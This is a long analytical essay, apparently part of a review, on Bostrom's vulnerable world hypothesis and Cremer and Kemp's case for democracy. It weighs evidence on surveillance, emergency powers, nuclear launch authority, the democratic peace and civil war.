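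Bostrom's argument still bears on present policy. He says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us a reason to want more surveillance and global governance, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and that we can't reasonably be confident it's false. Anyone who agrees has a reason to want more of both now. He says "almost nothing" about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. That may be fair for an audience of philosophers, but a minister who read only the paper's policy box would see the case for surveillance without his warnings about despots.

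### Tyranny, untrustworthy guards and gentler measures

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treats a lasting world tyranny as a global catastrophe in itself. Twentieth-century totalitarian regimes softened or fell partly because new leaders abandoned their predecessors' policies, as happened after Stalin and Mao, and partly because people could see that freer countries were doing better. Caplan feared that technology would help rulers screen out disloyal successors and that a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

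His worry is a particular problem for an argument that sets its threshold for devastation at 15% of humanity. Suppose a surveillance system would cut this century's risk of devastation from 10% to 4% but raise the risk of a permanent world tyranny from 1% to 3%. The system would prevent more disasters than it caused, but people could have rebuilt after the ones it prevented and could never escape the tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might therefore have the strongest reason to oppose it. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a worse one begun in a panic, and that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Both points could be true, but whether they justify building the system depends on how large the risks are, which nobody has measured.

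Cremer and Kemp object that the people who control surveillance are often the people who create the dangers, including powerful states, military industries and huge technology firms. The Soviet Union, for example, spied on its own citizens and secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the security police confiscated the hospital records. Making every Soviet citizen wear a "freedom tag", the surveillance device Bostrom imagines, would have helped the state keep the programme secret. Bostrom partly concedes the point, since he thinks stronger control at home might make states more dangerous to one another. He would add global governance to restrain them, but that leaves open who would restrain the global authority.

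In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes two gentler measures. The first is to map which possible technologies depend on which others, so that researchers can identify the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car because he knows roughly how its parts fit together. To critics who think the task is too complex, he answers that experts have often wrongly declared technologies impossible, so sceptics must prove that a map can't be made. But if governments are going to rely on the map for safety, the burden of proof seems to belong to its proponents. A good map would also help attackers by showing them which technologies to pursue.

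Ćirković's second measure is to oppose totalitarianism, because it may create people who want to destroy civilisation. The name comes from a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel isn't evidence about real terrorists, and Ćirković notes that her main ally is an American billionaire radicalised by environmentalism. But if he is right about even some attackers, an oppressive surveillance state would produce more of the people it was supposed to catch.

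Gentler measures, such as vaccines or protective masks, would not stop every Type 1 attack. They can't be enough while a Type 1 vulnerability lasts, because Bostrom defines it as one that makes devastation extremely likely unless the world changes. Whether any real technology will fit that definition is a factual question. If a good mask would stop most engineered viruses, a government should buy masks before it requires everyone to wear a camera.

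### How fear turns into power

*Securitisation* means moving an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a security threat that warrants exceptional powers. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars. In their account, someone declares that a danger threatens the existence of something valuable, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures it would normally reject, even if the danger is not real. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) discusses how the scholar Sears applied the theory to existential risk. Sears was largely positive about treating these risks as security matters because this makes them seem more important and urgent.

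Urgency can be useful, since governments often neglect prevention. But Cremer and Kemp worry that unelected military and intelligence staff would take charge, as they tend to do with security issues. Human extinction is especially likely to be handled this way because it endangers everything that anyone might value.

In *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, an article for BBC Future, Kemp (2021) warned that politicians tend to seek more power during crises. Cremer and Kemp use the same term for governments' habit of using emergencies to reassert their authority and hide how they exercise it. They cite disaster research which found that mass panic is largely a myth, while panic among elites is a real danger. On this view, emergency powers give more control to the people who are likely to overreact.

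Cremer and Kemp's leading example is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They connect it with PRISM, the programme for collecting internet communications that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. But PRISM rested on a different law, which Congress passed in 2008, nearly seven years after the attacks. The Patriot Act was the basis for another programme, which collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The difference matters because Congress had years to consider the 2008 law, which makes it hard to describe as a quick, unthinking reflex.

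### Emergency powers in practice

Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. They compared how countries fared in natural disasters, allowing for the severity of each disaster, and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. Damage to human rights was also greater where leaders could more easily declare an emergency.

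Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect the result about deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. But countries with frequent disasters and weak public services may also be more likely to write strong emergency powers into their constitutions, and more of their people would die in an earthquake regardless of those powers. Cremer and Kemp describe the finding as being about provisions that executives used, but Bjørnskov and Voigt measured the powers available under constitutions, so their result is weaker evidence about what happens when a leader invokes them.

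In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if a democracy normally had a 4% chance of starting to decline in a given year, it would have a 7% chance during an emergency, and most democracies would still avoid decline.

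Even so, emergency powers probably don't explain all of that 75% increase. Wars and insurgencies lead governments to declare emergencies and can also damage democracy directly, and a leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has an extra reason to declare an emergency. Researchers can adjust for the size of a war or the state of the economy, but it's much harder to adjust for a leader's intentions. The finding is still a good reason to watch governments closely during emergencies.

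Cremer and Kemp report that governments used emergency powers more in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, than in any earlier year. In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues examined 144 countries for seven kinds of violations of democratic standards, including emergency measures without a time limit, restrictions on the legislature, abusive enforcement and official disinformation. They found no sign that countries whose governments violated these standards more had fewer deaths from the virus.

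Official death counts are unreliable, especially under governments that restrict the press. But if repressive governments hid deaths, the figures would make repression look more effective than it was, which strengthens the finding that it had no visible benefit. On the other hand, some governments may have broken the rules because the virus was already out of control. The study also doesn't show that lockdowns failed, because a government could close schools for a month with parliament's approval and commit none of the seven violations.

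English law during the pandemic shows how far a democracy could go in restricting freedom. According to Prospect's *Taking liberties*, the health secretary reportedly said that people would be "forbidden from doing anything" unless the legislation allowed it. The legal scholar Alan Greene told the New Statesman that protecting life and keeping hospitals working were strong human-rights reasons for emergency powers, but he worried about the precedent, because an unpopular government facing an economic crisis might be tempted to abuse them. Small abuses had already happened. Policy Network's *Power and the pandemic* describes a police constable who was filmed suggesting that he could "make something up" to detain a young man. The article also argues that ministers chose to weaken parliamentary oversight and time limits, and that the virus did not force them to.

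### Mass surveillance and terrorism

Counterterrorism is the closest test of whether watching large populations can stop a few dangerous people. Cremer and Kemp say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented attacks in the United States. The best official support for this is a January 2014 report on the government's phone-records programme by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who had sent money to a Somali armed group and wasn't planning an attack.

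Six months later, the same board judged surveillance under the 2008 law much more favourably. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, this surveillance had given investigators their first lead to previously unknown terrorists or plots. In Britain, David Anderson, a former independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined the intelligence agencies' four bulk powers in 2016. He found a proven operational case for three of them, including bulk interception of communications, and a case in principle for the fourth, large-scale hacking.

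So Cremer and Kemp's claim holds for the phone records but is too strong for surveillance in general. Of the American programmes, the phone records programme achieved the least and came closest to watching everyone, since it collected records about huge numbers of people whom nobody suspected of anything. The second programme targeted particular foreigners abroad, about 89,000 of them in 2013, though it also collected the messages of Americans who communicated with them.

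Reviewers of secret programmes have to rely heavily on cases the agencies supply, and nobody can count the attackers who gave up for fear of surveillance. Even the favourable reviews are far from showing that a Panopticon would work. An agency that finds 30 plots has done something valuable even if it misses the thirty-first, but it would have failed if the thirty-first attacker could kill billions.

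### Nuclear weapons and the power of one person

Nuclear weapons have existed for over 80 years, so they show how governments handle a lasting catastrophic danger. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Advisers may object, but neither Congress nor the defence secretary has a veto. Cremer and Kemp recall Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training to launch missiles, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

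In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that a president's power to launch nuclear weapons is incompatible with democracy. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. A conventional war also needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers, who can refuse to fight, so a leader needs the population's consent in practice as well as in law. A president with nuclear missiles can kill more people than any army in history with the help of a few officers, and the public will learn of it too late to object.

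The president's control over nuclear weapons began partly as a limit on the military. The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses that after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express authority. Putting an elected civilian in charge was more democratic than leaving the decision to generals. The president's control was also less complete than it seemed. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, presidents had delegated launch authority several ranks down. In the Soviet Union, the plotters of the August 1991 coup held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a launch.

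Defenders of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons say that deterrence requires speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine much sooner. If a president had to assemble Congress before retaliating, an enemy might be more tempted to attack, hoping to destroy the American missiles while Congress was still debating. Slowing the decision down could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war.

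The need to decide within minutes is a good argument for letting one person order retaliation, but it became weaker once each side could hide missiles at sea. Bostrom reports that by the mid-1960s both superpowers had reasonably secure forces that could strike back after an attack, which many strategists credit with making the Cold War more stable. A president whose submarines will survive an attack can take longer to decide. The argument gives even less support to letting one person start a nuclear war. Bills in Congress since 2016 would bar the president from launching a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war that specifically authorises it. Opponents answer that the United States has long threatened to use nuclear weapons first to protect its allies, and that a public vote would warn the enemy. These are serious drawbacks, but Dahl argued that decisions about nuclear strategy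 are not purely technical, and that applies to weighing these drawbacks against the danger of a reckless president.

Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) traces how wartime secrecy about nuclear weapons became a permanent legal system. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and its leaders told only a handful of members of Congress what the money was for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information about nuclear weapons, which could include even ideas a private citizen worked out alone. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The article's writer, whom Bostrom quotes, thought secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from public scrutiny.

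Cremer and Kemp doubt that secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies, and Bostrom says it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. So even perfect secrecy would have delayed a rival superpower only briefly. Secrecy may have done more to slow poorer states and terrorists, who can't easily repeat the research. Deterrence also requires some secrets, such as where the submarines are. But it doesn't require keeping the public from knowing who has the authority to order a launch, and citizens who don't know that can't demand a change.

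### Making emergency powers end

Somebody has to enforce the limits that Mittiga would place on emergency powers. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required Yoon to comply, and he did before dawn. Four months later, the Constitutional Court removed him from office.

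In Britain, a court ruling and a time limit helped end the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Parliament had authorised this detention after the attacks of 2001, but the power would lapse unless Parliament renewed it. In December 2004, the country's highest court ruled by eight to one that the power was incompatible with human rights. The judges couldn't strike the law down, but ministers decided not to seek another renewal, and the power expired in March 2005. They replaced it with "control orders", which could still restrict suspects' freedom through curfews and electronic tags.

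A deadline also helped to end the American phone-records programme. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The relevant part of the Patriot Act was due to expire a few weeks later, so Congress had to act, and it passed a law that ended bulk collection. Without the deadline, the programme's opponents in Congress would have needed to win time for a new bill, while its supporters could have waited.

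How long emergency powers last depends partly on what happens if the legislature does nothing. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Every extension after the first needs a 60% majority, so opponents need fewer votes to block later extensions. In the United States, the president can renew a national emergency each year, and Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to overcome a veto and end it. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later.

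Governments can also get around time limits. British law lets ministers declare an emergency without parliament's consent. The Justice Gap warns that a cynical government could reissue emergency regulations every seven days, even if parliament voted them down. France ended its state of emergency in November 2017, after two years and six extensions, but only once parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

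All these safeguards would be harder to apply to the surveillance that Bostrom describes, because a legislature facing a permanent danger would probably renew the powers every time. Even if it let them lapse, the next government could switch the cameras back on. Legislators also need to be able to meet without the executive's permission. In Seoul, some climbed a fence to get past the police. If every member had been wearing a freedom tag, the president would have known where they were.

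## Democracy and war between states

Cremer and Kemp count war as a significant driver of global catastrophic risk and say that democracies make it less likely. They cite *The Democratic Peace* (2013), by Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett, which defends the narrower claim that democracies rarely fight *each other*. That could be true even of a democracy that repeatedly invaded dictatorships. Cremer and Kemp also say that women's suffrage reduces conflict, citing *The Suffragist Peace* (2020), by Barnhart, Trager and colleagues. That paper does argue that democracies are more peaceful in general, provided that women can vote.

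### Three versions of the democratic peace

Researchers use "democratic peace" for three different claims:

- *Dyadic*: two democracies are less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states are. A dyad is a pair.
- *Monadic*: a democracy is less likely than other states to go to war with anyone.
- *Systemic*: the world has fewer wars when more of its states are democracies.

Most studies support the claim that democracies rarely fight each other, but few researchers accept that democracies are more peaceful in general. Harald Müller and Jonas Wolff concluded that democracies might be slightly less warlike on average, but that they vary greatly in how readily they fight non-democracies. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that autocracies start conflicts with democracies more often than the reverse. Stephen Quackenbush and Michael Rudy confirmed this, but also found that democracies start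 wars against non-democracies more often than non-democracies start them against each other.

Peace between democracies doesn't guarantee a more peaceful world, because a new democracy may get on better with other democracies but worse with its autocratic neighbours. Suppose there are ten states in which democratic pairs never fight, each autocratic pair has a 1% chance of war per year, and each mixed pair has a 2% chance.

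| Democracies | Democratic pairs | Mixed pairs | Autocratic pairs | Expected wars per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 15 | 63 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 45 |
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This world needs seven democracies to be as safe as it was with none. If mixed pairs were no more dangerous than autocratic ones, every new democracy after the first would reduce the number of wars. So Cremer and Kemp's general claim could be true even if the monadic one is false, but it would then depend on how mixed pairs behave, and the source they cite for it doesn't cover that.

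### From Kant to Maoz and Russett

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who had to consent to a war would hesitate, because they would have to fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage. A monarch, he wrote, could go to war without giving up his banquets or hunts. Kant was defending republics, by which he meant representative governments with separate executive and legislative powers. He thought direct democracy was despotic. He also thought that lasting peace required a federation of free states and a right for foreigners to be received without hostility.

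The criminologist Dean Babst published the first statistical study in 1964. He examined major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between independent nations with elected governments. Few people noticed until Melvin Small and J. David Singer responded in 1976. They found only two marginal exceptions, but denied that the pattern was statistically significant. Most wars are between neighbours, and for much of the period few democracies bordered each other.

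Michael Doyle made the idea of a democratic peace much better known in 1983. He listed liberal states since the eighteenth century and found that they had kept peace among themselves while fighting many wars against other kinds of state. Ray (1998), in *Does Democracy Cause Peace?*, notes that this went against the realist tradition in international relations, which explains war mainly by the distribution of power between states. He says data and methods developed since the mid-1970s have produced impressive evidence for the democratic peace. In an influential 1993 study, Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett compared pairs of states from 1946 to 1986 and found that democratic pairs had fewer conflicts, even after accounting for wealth, economic growth, alliances, shared borders and the balance of military power.

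### How a dyad-year study works

Most of this research uses the *dyad-year*, one pair of states in one year, as its unit. France and Germany in 1913 and in 1914 count as two observations. A world of 179 states has 15,931 pairs, so 40 years of data contain more than 600,000 observations, nearly all of them peaceful. Many researchers keep only pairs that are neighbours or include a major power, because distant minor powers such as Bolivia and Nepal are unlikely to fight however they are governed.

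Researchers then have to decide which pairs count as democratic. They commonly use the Polity project's combined scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic states to 10 for the most democratic. They might require both states to score at least 6, or use the lower of the two scores on the assumption that the less democratic state is more likely to cause a conflict.

Researchers also have to define conflict. The usual threshold for war is 1,000 battle deaths, but few conflicts reach it. Researchers therefore often study *militarised interstate disputes*, which include threats and displays of force and are about 30 times as common as wars. This gives them more data, but disputes such as naval stand-offs over fishing are weak evidence about what might start a world war.

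A regression compares pairs of democracies with other pairs of states that are similar in distance, alliances, trade, relative power and time since their last conflict. One world war can set dozens of pairs fighting at once, so the observations aren't independent, and researchers who treated them as independent would be too confident in their results.

Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon questioned the whole approach in 2001. When they compared each pair of states with itself at different times, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as geography, the association between democracy and fewer disputes disappeared. This is a serious objection, but their method drops every pair that never had a dispute, because such a pair has no conflict years to compare with its peaceful ones. The result therefore excludes pairs of democracies that stayed at peace for the whole period,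 as the theory predicts they would.

### Which wars count

The number of exceptions to the theory that democracies don't fight each other depends on how democracy and war are defined. Small and Singer counted a state as democratic if, among other conditions, at least 10% of its adults could vote. In a 1995 book, James Lee Ray required half of adults to have the vote, as well as a peaceful transfer of power between parties after an election. His rule excludes the United States before 1800. Britain and Finland, both democracies, were formally at war during the Second World War because Finland was fighting the Soviet Union, but they hardly fought each other. The hardest recent case for the theory is probably the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan. Both had elected governments, but Pakistan's army chief overthrew the prime minister a few months later, and defenders of the theory can question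 how much control civilians had during the war.

Another way to deal with exceptions is to consider how the two sides saw each other. When Athens attacked Syracuse in 415 BC, both cities were arguably democracies. *Remarks on the Ancient Evidence for Democratic Peace* argues that perception matters here, and that most of the Athenian assembly arguably didn't think Syracuse behaved like a fellow democracy. But people may stop seeing a country as democratic because they have come to regard it as an enemy. In 1995 Ido Oren pointed out that Woodrow Wilson, as a political scientist, had admired imperial Germany's system of government long before he took the United States to war against it. If hostility shapes perceptions in this way, perceptions can't explain the absence of hostility between democracies.

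None of these cases refutes the claim that wars between democracies are rare. But there are so few such wars that reclassifying one or two cases can change an estimate considerably.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Something else could make countries both democratic and peaceful, and researchers can control only for the causes they have thought of. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, therefore calculated how strong an unknown cause would have to be to account fully for the association between democracy and peace.

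Their method comes from the 1950s debate about smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, and sceptics suggested that a gene made people both smoke and develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that such a gene could explain the whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if only people with the gene developed cancer, smokers would have nine times the cancer rate only if they were nine times as likely to carry it.

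Imai and Lo found that a hidden factor could account for the democratic peace only if its prevalence differed by a factor of 47 between democratic pairs of states and other pairs. For example, suppose unsettled borders caused every conflict and democracy prevented none. If 47% of other pairs had an unsettled border, at most 1% of democratic pairs could have one. By this measure, the association between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

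The result is less uniform when Imai and Lo divide the data by decade. In their appendix, financial openness, measured with data from the International Monetary Fund, is the only known rival cause strong enough in any decade, and it could account for the pattern of disputes in the 1980s. For deadly disputes in the same decade, democracy under one definition has no association with peace. For war in 1990–92, the strength a rival cause would need is infinite, because the calculation divides by zero. Wars between any two states are so rare that a few peaceful years among democracies are not surprising, so the infinite value is not overwhelming evidence.

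The comparison with smoking can also mislead. Doctors understand how smoke damages lungs, and lung cancer doesn't make people start smoking. But peace may help countries become democratic, which could explain some of the association between democracy and peace even without a hidden cause.

### Why democracies might not fight each other

Kant's explanation was that voters bear the costs of war. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, point out that this should make democracies peaceful towards everyone, since a war against a dictatorship also kills soldiers and costs money. They ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, telling some respondents that it was a democracy and others that it wasn't. Support for a military strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy.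 Respondents found a democracy less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack one, but they expected similar costs and chances of failure either way.

In these experiments, people showed more restraint towards governments like their own for reasons other than the danger to themselves. This counts against Cremer and Kemp's suggestion that their democratic fail-safe may simply be collective self-interest. Such restraint would give little protection to a country that voters saw as an undemocratic threat.

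A second explanation is that elected leaders depend more on winning wars than dictators do. A dictator may survive a defeat by continuing to pay a few generals and relatives, but an elected leader needs millions of supporters, too many to pay off individually. According to Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, democratic leaders therefore choose wars they expect to win and put great effort into them. When two democracies quarrel, each faces an opponent that would fight hard, so both have a strong reason to negotiate. The same reasoning predicts that democracies will be quite willing to attack weak autocracies.

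Shared norms could also produce a peace limited to democracies. Politicians who settle disputes at home by bargaining and voting may expect other elected leaders to do the same, but may not trust a dictator to do so. Other scholars emphasise credible signals. Two states may go to war because each thinks the other is bluffing. A democratic leader who backs down from a public threat can lose votes, which makes the threat more believable. If an opposition party supports the threat, a bluff is even less likely.

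Sebastian Rosato accepted the correlation in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003), but argued that these mechanisms don't work as their proponents claim. The United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, which doesn't look like respect for shared norms. Autocrats who lose wars may face exile, prison or death, so elected leaders don't obviously have more to fear from defeat. Most citizens of democracies don't fight or lose a relative when their country goes to war, and democracies fought many colonial wars. Rosato thought American power might explain the peace better.

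Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005) reply that most theories of the democratic peace are about probabilities, so examples of democracies behaving badly don't refute them. They also accuse Rosato of ignoring selection bias. If elected leaders fear defeat so much that they avoid every war they might lose, they will rarely lose one, and historians will find few cases of voters punishing them for it. The rarity of punishment would then be a sign that the threat worked.

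The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the problem Guatemala raises, because American voters couldn't punish their government for an operation it kept secret from them. If leaders can use covert action whenever a war would be unpopular, the absence of open wars between democracies makes them look more peaceful toward each other than they are.

### Markets, shared interests and settled borders

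Democracies may rarely fight each other because they have had little to fight about. Erik Gartzke measured how similar states' interests were by how often they voted the same way in the UN General Assembly, and found that this similarity accounted for much of the peace between democracies. Oneal and Russett answered that democracy causes states to vote alike. Gartzke continued the argument in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (2000). If democracy gives states similar interests, which then keep the peace, controlling for those interests understates democracy's effect. But if the interests have other causes, a study has to control for them to avoid giving democracy too much credit.

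Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) offers markets as an explanation for peace between democracies. Modern economies depend on skills and investment, which an invader can't easily carry off, so conquest is less profitable than it was when wealth came mainly from land. Open financial markets also help governments communicate, because a threat is more believable when it frightens investors and so hurts the economy of the government making it. When Gartzke controlled for economic development, financial openness and shared interests, joint democracy no longer had a significant effect on disputes. Dafoe reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that the effect returned when he changed some of the statistical assumptions.

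Michael Mousseau proposed that peace comes from "contract-intensive" economies, in which people usually deal with strangers through contracts instead of relying on family or patrons. *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* (Mousseau and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier finding that no two countries with such economies had fought a fatal conflict in the modern era, and that democracy had no significant effect.

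Cremer and Kemp cite an article that Dafoe, Oneal and Russett wrote partly to answer Mousseau. According to PoliSciData's *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, they found that he had miscoded the outcome he was trying to explain and measured joint democracy in a misleading way. He used spending on life insurance to measure how far an economy relied on contracts, but more than 90% of the values for his central variable were statistical estimates that filled gaps in the data. They corrected the errors, tried 144 versions of the analysis, all controlling for life insurance, and found substantial and robust support for the democratic peace.

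This shows that Mousseau's evidence didn't displace democracy as an explanation. It can't show that contracts are unimportant, because life insurance is a rough substitute for what he wanted to measure and most countries lacked good data even on that. The 144 versions also aren't independent tests, because they reuse much of the same history.

Dafoe, Oneal and Russett also challenged Gartzke and Alex Weisiger's argument that democracies become less friendly to one another as democracy spreads. When democracies are rare, a shared form of government may help them recognise allies. Once most states are democratic, it no longer distinguishes friends from enemies, and democracies may start to quarrel with one another. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett objected that Gartzke and Weisiger's tests didn't address this argument directly. After correcting the data and the tests, they found that pairs of democracies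 had become more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816. This gives some support to the systemic claim, but it concerns only pairs of democracies and doesn't show that war declined overall.

Douglas Gibler, in *Bordering on Peace* (2007), argues that peace leads to democracy more than democracy leads to peace. A country whose neighbours threaten its territory tends to keep a large army and rally behind a strong leader. Once its borders are settled, the army and the leader have less excuse for holding so much power, and democracy can develop. On this view, democracies rarely fight each other because they tend to emerge where states have already resolved the disputes most likely to cause wars. Gibler found that whether two states were both democracies had no significant effect on disputes between them after he controlled for the stability of their borders.

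Gibler and Andrew Owsiak later found that democracies were no more likely than other states to settle border disputes peacefully, which weakens the reply that democracies are better at settling borders. Imai and Lo's calculation is a better reply, since settled borders would have to be extraordinarily concentrated among democracies to explain the whole pattern. Settled borders could still explain a good part of it, particularly if they help create democracies. Reiter reviewed the research in 2017 and concluded that democracy does cause peace, at least between democracies. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, although nobody has shown which mechanism explains most of the effect.

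### Whether women's votes made democracies more peaceful

The suffrage study better supports Cremer and Kemp's general claim. Barnhart and colleagues start from evidence that women, on average, prefer more peaceful options than men and are less willing to threaten or start conflicts. Leaders who need women's votes should therefore be more cautious. Even a modest difference in opinion could change which side has a majority. If 53% of men and 43% of women favour a war, an all-male electorate approves it, but support falls to 48% once equal numbers of women vote.

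If women are more reluctant than men to fight any opponent, their votes should make a democracy more peaceful in general (the monadic peace). Their votes should also make pairs of democracies especially peaceful toward each other (the dyadic peace), because both governments answer to more cautious electorates.

Barnhart and colleagues combine results from many survey experiments in international relations to measure how men's and women's preferences differ when they respond to the same imagined crises. They then use historical data on conflicts between countries to test whether those preferences affected what states did. They find that women's suffrage combined with democratic institutions produces peace between democracies and makes democracies less prone to conflict overall. They conclude that the democratic peace depends on women having the vote.

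Researchers can separate the effects of women's suffrage from those of democracy because many countries let men vote long before women. In France, men gained a general right to vote in 1848 and women in 1944. Researchers can also study some autocracies that let women vote in elections that couldn't change the government.

| | Women could not vote | Women could vote |
|---|---|---|
| Elections could remove the government | France in 1910 | France in 1950 |
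| Elections could not remove the government | China in 1910 | Soviet Union in 1950 |

If elections alone made states peaceful, the effect should appear in France both before and after women gained the vote. If women's preferences are what matter, only France in 1950 should be more peaceful, because Soviet women could not vote out a government that wanted war. France fought long colonial wars in Indochina and Algeria soon after women began to vote. This counts against the second explanation, but a claim about averages can be true despite one exception.

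The timing of women's suffrage makes the comparison harder. German women and most British women over 30 won the vote in 1918, American women in 1920, and French, Italian and Japanese women around the end of the Second World War. The years after 1945 also brought nuclear weapons and a large American alliance, either of which could have reduced war between democracies. Comparing countries within the same period helps, but few comparisons are useful because only a handful of countries let women vote in national elections before 1914, and nearly every democracy did by the 1950s. Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971, and it had avoided foreign wars since 1815.

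Wars can also change what people want. Siegel (2023) recalls that when war broke out in 1914, the president of the French Union for Women's Suffrage told members to put aside their campaign for the vote. In *The peaceful case for giving women the vote*, she reviews the book Barnhart and Trager later wrote on the subject and finds its argument persuasive but not perfect.

Even if the study is right, the effect came from what the new voters wanted, not from inclusion itself. Enfranchising a group that was more eager to fight would presumably have made war more likely. So the result is weaker support than it first seems for Cremer and Kemp's view that a more diverse public will block dangerous measures.

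### Nuclear powers and great wars

The wars most likely to cause a global catastrophe are those between nuclear powers. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. Even if we count the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel as democracies, only ten pairs consist of two democracies. The dyadic peace is no reason to expect peace within the other 26, which include the United States and Russia, the United States and China, and India and Pakistan.

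The only state that has used nuclear weapons in war was a democracy. The American bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had killed at least 110,000 people by the end of the year. The United States was fighting an autocracy that had attacked it first, so the bombings are consistent with the dyadic peace. They are also a poor test of whether voters restrain their leaders, because hardly any voters knew the bomb existed. But if voters can restrain leaders only when they know about a weapon, this safeguard would be least useful for secret programmes, which need it most.

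Great wars are also too rare to support confident conclusions. Suppose a world war had a 1% chance of starting in any year, about the rate implied by two in the past two centuries. The chance of going 80 years without one would be about 45%, even if nothing had made the world safer. Using a more careful model of wars since 1823, Aaron Clauset estimated in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was statistically distinguishable from a lucky run.

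Evidence from small disputes can't fill this gap. Whatever stops democracies from sending warships to threaten each other might not stop a nuclear war. A government could settle many fishing disputes peacefully and still fail in a crisis that could kill billions.

Any protection also depends on how many democracies there are. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. By that count, 24% of all pairs of countries consist of two democracies, and half consist of a democracy and an autocracy. If ten democracies became autocracies, the number of pairs of democracies would fall by more than a fifth. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946, though nearly all were within countries.

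Trying to prevent war by creating more democracies carries its own risk. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder agree that mature democracies haven't fought each other, but find that countries moving towards democracy are especially likely to go to war. In a reanalysis, Bear Braumoeller finds this danger only in countries where the executive lacks sufficient power and institutional strength. In such a country, politicians who have just started competing for votes may win them by stirring up hatred of a neighbouring country before courts, parties or a free press are strong enough to stop them. If the country has nuclear weapons, its transition also puts the rest of the world at risk.

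## Democracy and violence, repression and famine within states

Most armed conflicts take place within countries, so testing Cremer and Kemp's claim that democracy limits harm requires looking beyond wars between states. Their other main example is famine, which harms a government's own population. Political scientists have also compared democracies with other states on civil war, mass killing and repression.

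### Civil war

*Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (Hegre, Ellingsen et al., 2001) examined civil wars between 1816 and 1992. It found few in full democracies or harsh autocracies and more in the regimes between them, called *anocracies*. The risk of civil war therefore follows an inverted U as countries become more democratic. The usual explanation is that a harsh dictatorship leaves its opponents little chance to organise, while a full democracy gives them a way to win power without fighting. An anocracy may let opponents organise but give them no peaceful way to win power.

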